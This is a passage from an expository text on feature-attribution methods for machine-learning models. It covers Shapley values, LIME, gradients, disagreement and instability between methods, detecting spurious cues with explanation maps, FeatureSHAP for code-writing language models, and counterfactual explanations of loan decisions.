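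For local sensitivity, the plain gradient provably gets every case right if the change is small enough. A score that ignores the baseline can therefore be more reliable for this purpose than one that satisfies more axioms.

The worst case might be rare in practice, so they also examined averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the contribution disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test of recourse and spurious features. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing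 on images.

Their remedy is to define the task precisely and then query the model directly. An engineer can test whether a model is sensitive to a feature by trying many nearby values and checking whether the output changes. This never raises a false alarm, and the chance of missing a real effect shrinks with each query as long as the output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels, and the engineer wants to detect changes of more than 1% in the output when the pixels change by 5%. About 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of such effects. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this approach suits narrow questions. For applicant B, two runs are enough. Raising B's savings leaves the approval probability at 0.38, and cleaning the payment record raises it to 0.62.

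The theorem does not show that contributions are wrong as contributions. In the example above, income does account for the difference of 1 between the applicant and the baseline in both models. The theorem also does not rule out reliable inferences when an engineer knows more about the model, such as that it is linear or that its output never falls as income rises. It does not apply to yes-or-no features. If a model uses only the payment record, the record's contribution from a baseline of 0 is exactly the effect of changing it. Conditional SHAP falls outside the theorem when features are correlated, because it can credit features the model ignores and so is not linear in the required sense. But when features are independent, it coincides with interventional SHAP, and the theorem applies.

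The theorem concerns what a user can infer from a single method, but later papers have misreported it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and conclude that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

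### How often methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They cared most about which features ranked highest, followed by the direction of each feature's effect and the order of the top features. All but one thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable across methods.

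Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one explanation of a loan decision gives income 0.5, savings 0.3 and payment record −0.2, while another gives income 0.6, savings 0.1 and payment record 0.2. Features rank by absolute value, and k, the number of top features compared, is 3 here.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
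| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same rank with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features that both lists put in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones | 0.5 |

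One study compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs, using enough samples that more would hardly have changed the scores. One model, a neural network, used seven features to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

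On the tables, gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Much of this disagreement arises because gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients measure contribution.

Agreement between methods also depends on which features they score. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when both scored the same large regions. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001.

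*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) accounts for such results by treating each method as a local approximation of the model. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they approximate and how they measure the error. Applicant A's scores fit this description. The gradient (0, 1, 1) correctly predicts that losing a tenth of A's savings would lower the loan score by 0.1, but it wrongly predicts that losing all income would make no difference. The LIME coefficients (1, 0.5, 0.5) correctly predict the effect of losing all income but understate the effect of the small loss of savings by half. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Han and colleagues prove that every method based on altered inputs has some neighbourhood in which it fails to match the model. Someone choosing between two conflicting explanations should therefore first decide which changes to the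 input they care about.

People rarely choose this way. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to another 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities. When participants saw a disagreement, they preferred KernelSHAP 67% of the times it was shown and gradient times input only 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition favor plausible explanations, and they would reject a faithful explanation of a model that had learned something wrong.

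In the study, 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. This headline figure comes from only 14 participants, those who had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree. This could make a model easier to explain, since methods tend to converge as a model becomes more linear. But agreement alone is poor evidence of faithfulness. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients agree on many images, and both can show the outline of a bird even when the network's weights are random.

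### Collinear features and retraining

Even with a single method, the ranking of features can change when an engineer retrains the model. Caraker and colleagues prove that some instability is unavoidable when features are collinear. Their theorem concerns global rankings, such as those from averaging the absolute SHAP values over a dataset. They define three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
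- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

Here, *faithful* means only that the ranking matches the scores, which may describe the model inaccurately. *Complete* does not refer to contributions adding up to a total.

The theorem assumes the *Rashomon property*: for any two features in the same collinear group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. The proof is short:

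1. Suppose a ranking has all three properties, and take two collinear features, x1 and x2.
2. Because the ranking is complete, it puts one above the other. Say it puts x1 above x2.
3. Because it is stable, it does so for every model.
4. But some model scores x2 higher, and a ranking faithful to that model has to put x2 above x1. This is a contradiction.

The earlier duplicate columns are the simplest case. One perfect model copies x1 and another copies x2, so no fixed order can match both.

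This argument depends entirely on the Rashomon property, which Caraker and colleagues argue must hold if training is random and treats the two features alike. Correlation alone is not enough. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so in only 2%. In data from the lender Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable, although one had a correlation of 0.86.

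It is less clear how much two features' true effects must differ to prevent reversals. When the features have a correlation of 0.9 and their true effects differ by 0.2, the reversal rate is 48% in one experiment and zero in another.

To check whether the explanation method was causing the instability, they applied KernelSHAP to neural networks trained on the breast cancer data. When they retrained the network, 87% of feature pairs had reversal rates above 10%. When they kept one network and changed only the random sample that KernelSHAP used, 11% of pairs did.

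Their best-known figure is that 52 of 77 public datasets (68%) show unstable rankings. For each dataset, they trained 20 boosted tree ensembles with different random seeds and compared how the models ranked each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models (at least 3 of the 20) had the less common order. The unstable pair could be anywhere in the ranking, so the figure does not support their introduction's suggestion that the most important feature changed in 68% of datasets.

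The definition also makes datasets with many features more likely to count. Of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features, 12 counted, compared with 40 of the other 43. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, but chance can also raise the figure. A pair that reverses in 5% of models in the long run has about a 7.5% chance of reversing in 3 or more of 20, and a large dataset may contain hundreds of such pairs.

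### Averaging over models, and its price

The proposed remedy, DASH, is to train many models, calculate each feature's importance in each, and average the results. If half the models copy x1 and half copy x2, the two features get equal averages. With a limited number of models, the averages will differ slightly by chance, so an engineer tests whether each difference is larger than chance would explain and reports a tie if it isn't. The resulting ranking is stable but can leave some features tied.

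On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. Their summary puts the rate below 1% with 25 models, but the two tumour measurements still swapped places 29.8% of the time with that many. They report no reversals for that pair with 50 models, but this is probably an artefact, because they trained only 50 models in total and every average of 50 would have been the same. Their formula estimates that this pair needs about 120 models to bring reversals down to 5%.

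Another drawback is that the average describes a group of models, but the lender uses only one. In a simulation with several correlated types of income, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of refused applicants would get a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender consulted. Averaging gives each applicant one consistent reason. But if the lender's actual model relies on salary and ignores bonuses, a notice that lists the two as equally important misstates why that model refused the applicant. It would also hide the risk of bad salary data, just as refitting hid the risk of bad data in x1. DASH suits a researcher who wants to know which features tend to matter in models of this kind, while an engineer debugging one model needs that model's own scores.

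Caraker and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify the theorem and many further results. The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but several of the numerical bounds also depend on assumptions about how models train. For boosted trees, they derive that the dominant feature in a collinear group gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the others, where ρ is the correlation. This assumes that importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on a feature, and that the feature chosen first takes a particular share of the splits. Lean confirms that the formula follows from these assumptions, but it does not check whether real trees satisfy them.

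The formula matched their experiments poorly. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.26 between the split counts, but they measured 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three. They recommend treating such bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. The claim that a pair's order is a coin flip also requires the two features to play identical roles in the data and in training, which real features do only approximately.

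## What engineers learn from the scores

Engineers can work with imperfect scores because they rarely have to act on a score alone. When a score is surprisingly high, they can investigate by examining the data or running the model again.

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at around thirty organisations. Six of the eight deployments they list used feature scores, and Shapley values were the most common kind. At one company that explains credit models for banks, risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values before launch to check that the model relied on the features a person would use. No interviewee reported deploying a global method.

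Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found similar habits when they asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 71% had used feature attribution, with 16 techniques among them. Their goals included understanding patterns in data (59%) and debugging models (53%). They chose methods more often for ease of use (53%) than for the rigorous research behind them (29%), and 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Three quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful, although satisfied users may have been more likely to answer.

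Of the 15 language-technology experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient methods. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), practitioners increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter most to their audience.

### Leaked and mislabelled data

A feature *leaks* if it reveals the outcome in the training data but will not when the model is in use. For example, a lender's file might include the number of calls from debt collectors, which is zero for nearly everyone who repaid. Permutation importance is well suited to finding leaks because shuffling such a column would greatly reduce the model's accuracy, which puts the column near the top of the ranking.

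In text, the leak may be spread over many words, so local scores are more useful. LIME's inventors studied a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94.0% of test posts correctly, but it could use message headers and authors' names to do so. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. Removing many of these words from the training posts lowered accuracy on test posts to 88.6% but raised it on web pages to 69.0%.

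Feature scores are less useful for finding wrong labels. Baehrens and colleagues were lucky that the dash among their handwritten 2s had an odd-looking explanation vector. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs after flipping 10% of the training labels. For every method, the maps for mislabelled images were similar to those from a network that had learned the correct labels, scoring between 0.73 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. This is probably because the bird is the relevant part of the picture whether the label is "bird" or "dog".

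Comparing predictions with labels is a more direct check and needs no feature scores. In the same study, people who tested a mislabelled model did reject it, but mainly because they saw its wrong predictions.

### Horses, huskies and other spurious cues

A *spurious cue* is correlated with a class in the training data but has no real connection to it. Engineers call reliance on such cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was actually reading the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). Local scores are well suited to detecting this reliance because a cue may appear in only some inputs, and in a different place each time.

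The best-known real case also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on 9,963 public photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming the photograph's source, which nobody had noticed before.

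Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested this lead by cutting out the tag, which greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision but barely affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

A person who looks at only a few maps will probably miss such a cue unless it is fairly common. If a fifth of the pictures contain it, ten random maps have an 89% chance of including at least one. If only 1% contain it, the chance is below 10%. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy, which automatically groups similar maps so that a person can inspect whole groups. It found four groups for horses. One showed horses with riders, another showed hurdles and other riding scenery, and two showed the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

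SpRAy also showed that the neural network had learned to use image padding as a cue for aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so software had padded the edges, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output, though Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the cue when they inspected maps by eye.

One company in the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues had a similar problem with videos of drivers. Its model for detecting raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. Maps helped the engineers find such errors in small datasets, but nobody could review 100 million frames, and averaging pixel scores across videos was meaningless. The company had also considered grouping the maps.

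"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a test of whether people would notice a cue planted in a classifier's training data. The researchers trained the classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two were wrong, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, and answered the questions again.

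| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large improvement, but nearly half the students had already suspected the snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may also have helped. Snow is large and familiar, so it is easy to recognise in an explanation.

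### When nobody knows the cue in advance

The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues also planted a cue, by placing every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The maps highlighted the backgrounds, but when 54 people used maps to decide whether to recommend a model for sale, they did not firmly reject the model that relied on backgrounds. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), its median rating was 2 with gradients or SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for a normal model. With Integrated Gradients, both models got 3.

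Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied engineers who do not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They classed a model as faulty if adding the cue moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the class linked to the cue, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. They tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and again scored how similar the maps were.

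The results for the tag were:

| Comparison | Similarity | What it means for an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.47 to 0.88 | The map can confirm a suspected tag |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.41 to 0.81 | The map can highlight a tag that the model ignores |
| Faulty and normal models' maps of an untagged image | 0.32 to 0.75 | The maps differ, but do not show the tag |

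Guided backpropagation was best at confirming the tag but also the most prone to false alarms, which fits its failure in the earlier randomisation tests. None of the methods reliably detected reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps cannot reveal an unknown cue. There is some reason to doubt this, because the faulty model's maps did differ from the clean model's on untagged images. For every method except guided backpropagation, their similarity was at most 0.42, close to what the researchers call weak. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses such comparisons to argue that some explanations may help even when the cue is unknown. However, an engineer usually has no clean model, and a difference between two maps does not identify the cue.

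The 2022 study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The faulty model's median rating was 3 out of 5 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 without explanations. Warning people about possible cues changed neither figure. The maps seem to have made people less confident in the model without persuading them to reject it. The rating was 2 only among people who had received the warning and saw scores for whole concepts chosen in advance, such as stripes.

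Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag without knowing about it beforehand, but their maps included tagged pictures, and the tag was visible and well away from the horse. A blur across the background, or a cue missing from the inspected images, would have been much harder to find, so their discovery does not contradict these results.

### Pruning features and comparing models

One data scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that 5 features might work as well as the current 60. Refitting the model without the other 55 would test this, but many tools instead rank features by the average size of their local scores. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls such rankings "makeshift" because the local methods behind them were not designed to describe a whole model.

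Refitting can still mislead engineers when a feature leaks. In the newsgroup example, removing the headers and names lowered accuracy on the test posts, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy would have kept them. Finding the fault required data from elsewhere or a person who recognised the words as irrelevant. That judgement can be quick. In the LIME paper's experiment, crowd workers without machine-learning training used LIME explanations to mark about 200 words for deletion, in three rounds of under four minutes each, and the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages.

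The same example shows why an engineer who selects a model by accuracy alone can choose the wrong one. To compare two models, an engineer can run the same local method on both, with the same settings and inputs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with their two horse classifiers. In a simulation, LIME's inventors trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. Ten artificial features predicted the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. A simulated user chose the forest whose predictions depended less on those features, and picked the better forest more often with LIME than with a cruder method that removes features one by one. However, the simulated user could recognise every artificial feature, which a real engineer could not.

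### Drift and scientific hypotheses

After deployment, a model's inputs can *drift* away from the training data, and several data scientists told Bhatt and colleagues that this worried them. One organisation could already measure how much each feature was drifting but wanted to know which drifting features mattered to the model. The teams that wanted this did not yet use explanation tools, so their interest is not evidence that feature scores work for monitoring.

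The loan model shows why contributions might help when features drift. Suppose every applicant's income falls from 2 to 1.5 and their savings fall by 0.5. Both features have drifted equally far, but the fall in income does not affect any score. If 70% of applicants have clean records, the fall in savings lowers the average score by 0.35. Contributions measured against last year's applicants would show this difference. The lender could also compute them before knowing who had repaid, which it could not do with permutation importance.

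Scientists who want hypotheses about the world can use refitting or conditional importance, averaged over many retrained models. Local scores can add exceptions. For example, Baehrens and colleagues found that a toxicophore had an unexpectedly weak effect in steroids. Either kind of score may reflect how people collected the data. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which would be a poor basis for a hypothesis about bones.

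### How well data scientists read the scores

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the task and asked a question about each. Five participants used SHAP, and six used a readable model with its own charts.

| Problem | Noticed by |
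|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might not suit current use | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified examples were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| For a tenth of the high earners, the average age of 38 had replaced the real age | 4 of 11 |
| Education appeared twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

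The false ages made predicted income jump at 38, and the charts showed the jump clearly. One participant accepted it anyway: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score shown in a chart for a single prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all. About half the participants saw manipulated charts in which the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they were just as willing to deploy it. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Participants also interpreted the readable model's charts more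 accurately than SHAP's.

These results may overstate the problem, since survey participants could not explore the data or run the model. But the 11 people in the smaller study could do both, and they found only two or three of the six problems on average.

### From a lead to a test

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed from an input and its prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such a reasoner could work out everything in the explanation. Real people cannot extract everything from the input, so an explanation may still help them. Guo and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's value by how much it improves people's decisions.

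The proof applies less directly when an engineer wants to know what a particular network has learned. A gradient depends on the network's parameters, so it can contain information that a single prediction does not. It can also save the engineer time by narrowing down what to test next.

If a map highlights a tag in the corner of an X-ray, an engineer can add the tag to other images, remove it from this one, and see whether the predictions change. If they do not, the highlight was a false alarm, and the test took only a few minutes. If they do, the engineer can cut the tags out of the training images, retrain the network, and repeat the test. A second explanation method may suggest other places to look, but agreement between methods would not prove that the tag matters.

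In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues separated faulty models from normal ones by adding the cue and counting how many predictions changed, which required no feature scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend similar direct queries for questions that engineers cannot reliably answer from contributions. Once an engineer suspects a particular cue, a direct test provides better evidence than a map.

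Feature scores are more useful for finding a model's faults than for showing that it has none. An engineer can test a highlighted cue and discard it if it is a false lead, but may never think to test a cue that the scores don't highlight.

### Attribution for language models that write code

Engineers now also want to know which parts of a prompt shaped the output of a large language model. A score for every token is hard to read, because a single requirement may cover dozens of tokens. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, introduce FeatureSHAP, which scores larger units in four steps:

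1. Divide the prompt into meaningful parts, such as separate requirements or blocks of code.
2. Remove different combinations of parts and run the model on what remains.
3. Measure how similar each new output is to the original.
4. Use these similarities as the value function and calculate a Shapley value for each part.

The method is model-agnostic, so it also works on models whose parameters are secret. Grouping 200 tokens into eight parts reduces the number of combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to a manageable 256. A part with a score near zero may be a requirement that the model ignored, or one that it would have met anyway. The developer has to check the code to find out which.

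Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP on four models that wrote code from descriptions and summarised existing code. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt and kept only the cases where the output was unchanged. The sentence should then score near zero, and its average score was between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for randomly assigned scores. Keeping only these cases makes the test easier, because removing the sentence from the full prompt is guaranteed to have no effect, so it could gain credit only when other parts were missing too.

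A harder version of the test used sentences from other prompts in the same collection. FeatureSHAP gave them average scores of 0.009 to 0.035. GPT-5-mini, which read the prompt and output and estimated the importance of each part, gave them 0.014 to 0.031. FeatureSHAP more often gave a score of exactly zero, but its advantage was small for a method that has to run the model many times. Both tests cover only irrelevant parts of the prompt, so they do not show whether FeatureSHAP ranks the relevant parts correctly.

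In a survey, 37 people, mostly doctoral or master's students, rated six FeatureSHAP explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. However, participants judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted parts matched their own idea of what was important, which measures plausibility instead. The survey did not test whether the explanations helped them make better decisions about the code. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but neglected the others.

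## What a non-expert asks of an explanation

Applicant B, who has a bad payment record, has only the lender's refusal letter to explain the decision. Whether the letter explains anything depends on what people normally want when they ask why something happened. Philosophers and psychologists had studied this long before anyone tried to explain a classifier. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from this research and complained that most work on explaining AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions instead. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, used the same research to judge methods such as LIME and explanation vectors.

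Both papers lead to similar demands on an explanation. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they want one or two reasons instead of a complete list. Someone who has received an unfavorable decision also wants reasons they can dispute and some idea of what to do next.

### Why this rather than that

According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually have in mind an alternative they expected, which he calls the *foil*, even if they don't mention it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door if the foil is leaving it closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that too. Some philosophers deny that every question has a foil, since a curious person may want a full causal explanation. But B expected a loan, so B's foil is approval.

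Three sets of scores for B differ in how well they fit that question:

| Score | Income | Savings | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from an applicant with nothing, (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation vector | 0 | 0 | 0.235 |
| Shapley values from an ordinary approved applicant, (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Nothing in the first row seems to count against B, although only a clean record would change the decision. A defender of Shapley values can fairly reply that the method already includes a foil, the baseline, and that the lender should have used the baseline in the third row. A score can therefore answer a layperson's question only if someone chooses the foil to fit that question.

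The explanation vector also identifies the record, and it needs no baseline, but this is partly luck. Suppose applicant C has B's income and bad record but no savings. Savings have no effect while the record is bad, and the record has no effect while savings are zero, so C's vector is (0, 0, 0). C could still get the loan with a clean record and savings above 0.5. Shapley values with the baseline (1, 1, 1) are more useful here because they give C's savings and record −0.5 each.

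Even "why was I refused?" can have several foils. Miller describes a scheme by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that separates comparisons between two outcomes for one thing, between two things, and between two times. B might be asking why a neighbour got the loan and B didn't, in which case the neighbour is the right baseline, or what has changed since last year, when the same lender approved B's application.

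Suppose B had savings of 2 and a clean record last year, which gave a score of 3. Measured from that baseline, B's Shapley values are (0, −0.5, −1.5), which correctly divide the two-point fall. Spending some savings did not contribute to the refusal, since B would score 2 and be approved today if the record were still clean, but B could easily conclude from these values that it did. Even the right foil does not prevent this mistake, because Shapley values divide up a number, while B is asking about a decision with a threshold.

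### A few reasons instead of a full list

Miller finds that people rarely expect a complete account of an event's causes. They pick one or two, often abnormal ones, and the choice also depends on what the listener already knows. Software usually picks the features with the largest scores. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that statistical weight is only part of what makes a reason relevant to someone. If income had the largest score for almost every applicant, B would learn little about this refusal from hearing that income mattered.

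A ranking makes it easy to select reasons if each feature represents a separate reason, and LIME even lets the user set the number of features in advance. But suppose a model uses ten closely related measures of late payment, each with a contribution of −0.1, and four unrelated features with −0.15 each. A letter listing the top four features would omit late payment, although the ten measures together lowered the applicant's score by a full point and the other four features lowered it by only 0.6. The lender could avoid this by adding up the contributions of related features before ranking them, but someone would have to decide which features belong together.

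Miller also concludes that people find causes more satisfying than statistics. Someone told that applicants with missed payments default more often may still want to know why, and they can't learn that from a feature score. A loan officer could suggest that missed payments are a sign of money trouble, but that would be the officer's own theory.

### Reasons to dispute and something to do

To contest a decision, B needs to know which facts the lender used and whether they were right. A score of −1 for the payment record helps because B can ask to see the record and may find that it belongs to somebody with the same name. The score would be less useful if the record were accurate but B thought the rule was unfair. Miller separates explaining how a decision came about from justifying it, and feature scores do only the first.

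The lender may also prefer that B not argue. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that whoever gives an explanation can choose one that discourages questions, for example by citing an acceptable feature that stands in for a legally protected one. The lender's freedom to choose the baseline makes this easier. Publishing the baseline in advance would limit the abuse, though most applicants would not know how to interpret it.

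They also recommend a conversation instead of a single statement, because people ask follow-up questions and argue about the answers. Feature scores are compatible with this. A lender could let B name a comparison, such as the neighbour, and calculate new scores in seconds, which is not possible in a printed letter.

Feature scores are least useful as advice. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that contributions cannot reliably show whether raising a feature would help, unless one knows more about the model. The explanation vector does give the direction of a small change, but B's record is either clean or not, and B cannot undo a missed payment. Nobody designed these scores as advice, but a person who has just been refused a loan is likely to read them that way.

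### Common misreadings

| Misreading | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The score is a cause in the world | B's record has a score of −1, so missed payments make people default | The score concerns the model's output. Losing a job could cause both the missed payments and the default |
| The score is advice | B's income contributes 1, so earning more should help | B already earns more than the required amount, so extra income changes nothing |
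| Zero means irrelevant | B's record has a score of 0 when the baseline is (0, 0, 0), so it did not matter | The score is zero because the baseline has a bad record too. The record alone guarantees the refusal |
| Precision means certainty | The entry 0.235 has three decimals, so it must be reliable | The number is exact for this model, but retraining could change it, and even change the main reason for a refusal |

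Experts make these mistakes too, but they have ways to catch them. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare simplified accounts of a classifier to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows these limits can use the approximation safely. People affected by a classifier's decision usually don't know the limits of a simplified account, so Mittelstadt and colleagues call its value to them "highly questionable".

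Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest printing the limits of the scores next to them. For B, the note would have to explain that the scores compare B with a particular applicant, that they describe the model and not B's finances, and that B cannot tell from them what to change. This would make the letter much longer than the explanation B wanted.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different for the model to make a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they argue that none of this requires describing the model's internal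 logic.

To find a counterfactual c for an input x, they solve

arg min over c, max over λ of λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x).

Here f is the model's output, T is the output the person wants, and d measures the distance between c and x. The first term penalises alternatives whose output differs from T, and the second penalises those far from the person's real situation. Raising the weight λ forces the output closer to T.

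B's letter could then read: "We refused your application because of your payment record. With a clean record and everything else unchanged, we would have approved it." This explanation takes the threshold into account, which most feature scores don't. It is also exact, because anyone with access to the model can enter B's details with a clean record and confirm the approval, whereas LIME's surrogate only approximates the model. The lender also doesn't have to reveal its formula.

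A purely numerical search could still go wrong. It would stop when B's record rose slightly above 0.5, since that is enough for approval, but a record is either clean or not. The search has to limit yes-or-no features to those two values.

Most refusals also have many counterfactuals. Suppose applicant D has a clean record, 0.4 of the required income and savings of 0.8, for a score of 1.2. D would be approved with an income just above 0.7, with savings just above 1.1, or with a little over 0.15 more of each. If d is the straight-line distance, the closest counterfactual changes both equally. If the lender instead records savings in dollars, at $10,000 per unit, the closest counterfactual changes almost only income. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure the distance between possible worlds. They recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals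 and considering which features a person can change.

The lender can still choose which counterfactuals to show. It could tell D about savings and never mention income. Each statement would be true, but D would learn little about whether the model as a whole is reasonable. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly caution that a counterfactual is a single data point and is useless to someone who wanted to know about a different one.

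A counterfactual may also be impossible to achieve. Nobody can become younger or erase a missed payment, although B might get the record corrected if it is wrong. Other changes have side effects. If D takes a better-paid job, income rises but time with the current employer drops to zero, and a model that uses both features may refuse D again. The definition leaves out such effects because it keeps all other features fixed. Wachter and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no knowledge of causes in the world. Describing the model doesn't require this knowledge, but advising an applicant does. If the lender retrains the model before D reapplies, meeting the old target may no longer be enough.

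### Interpretable models from the start

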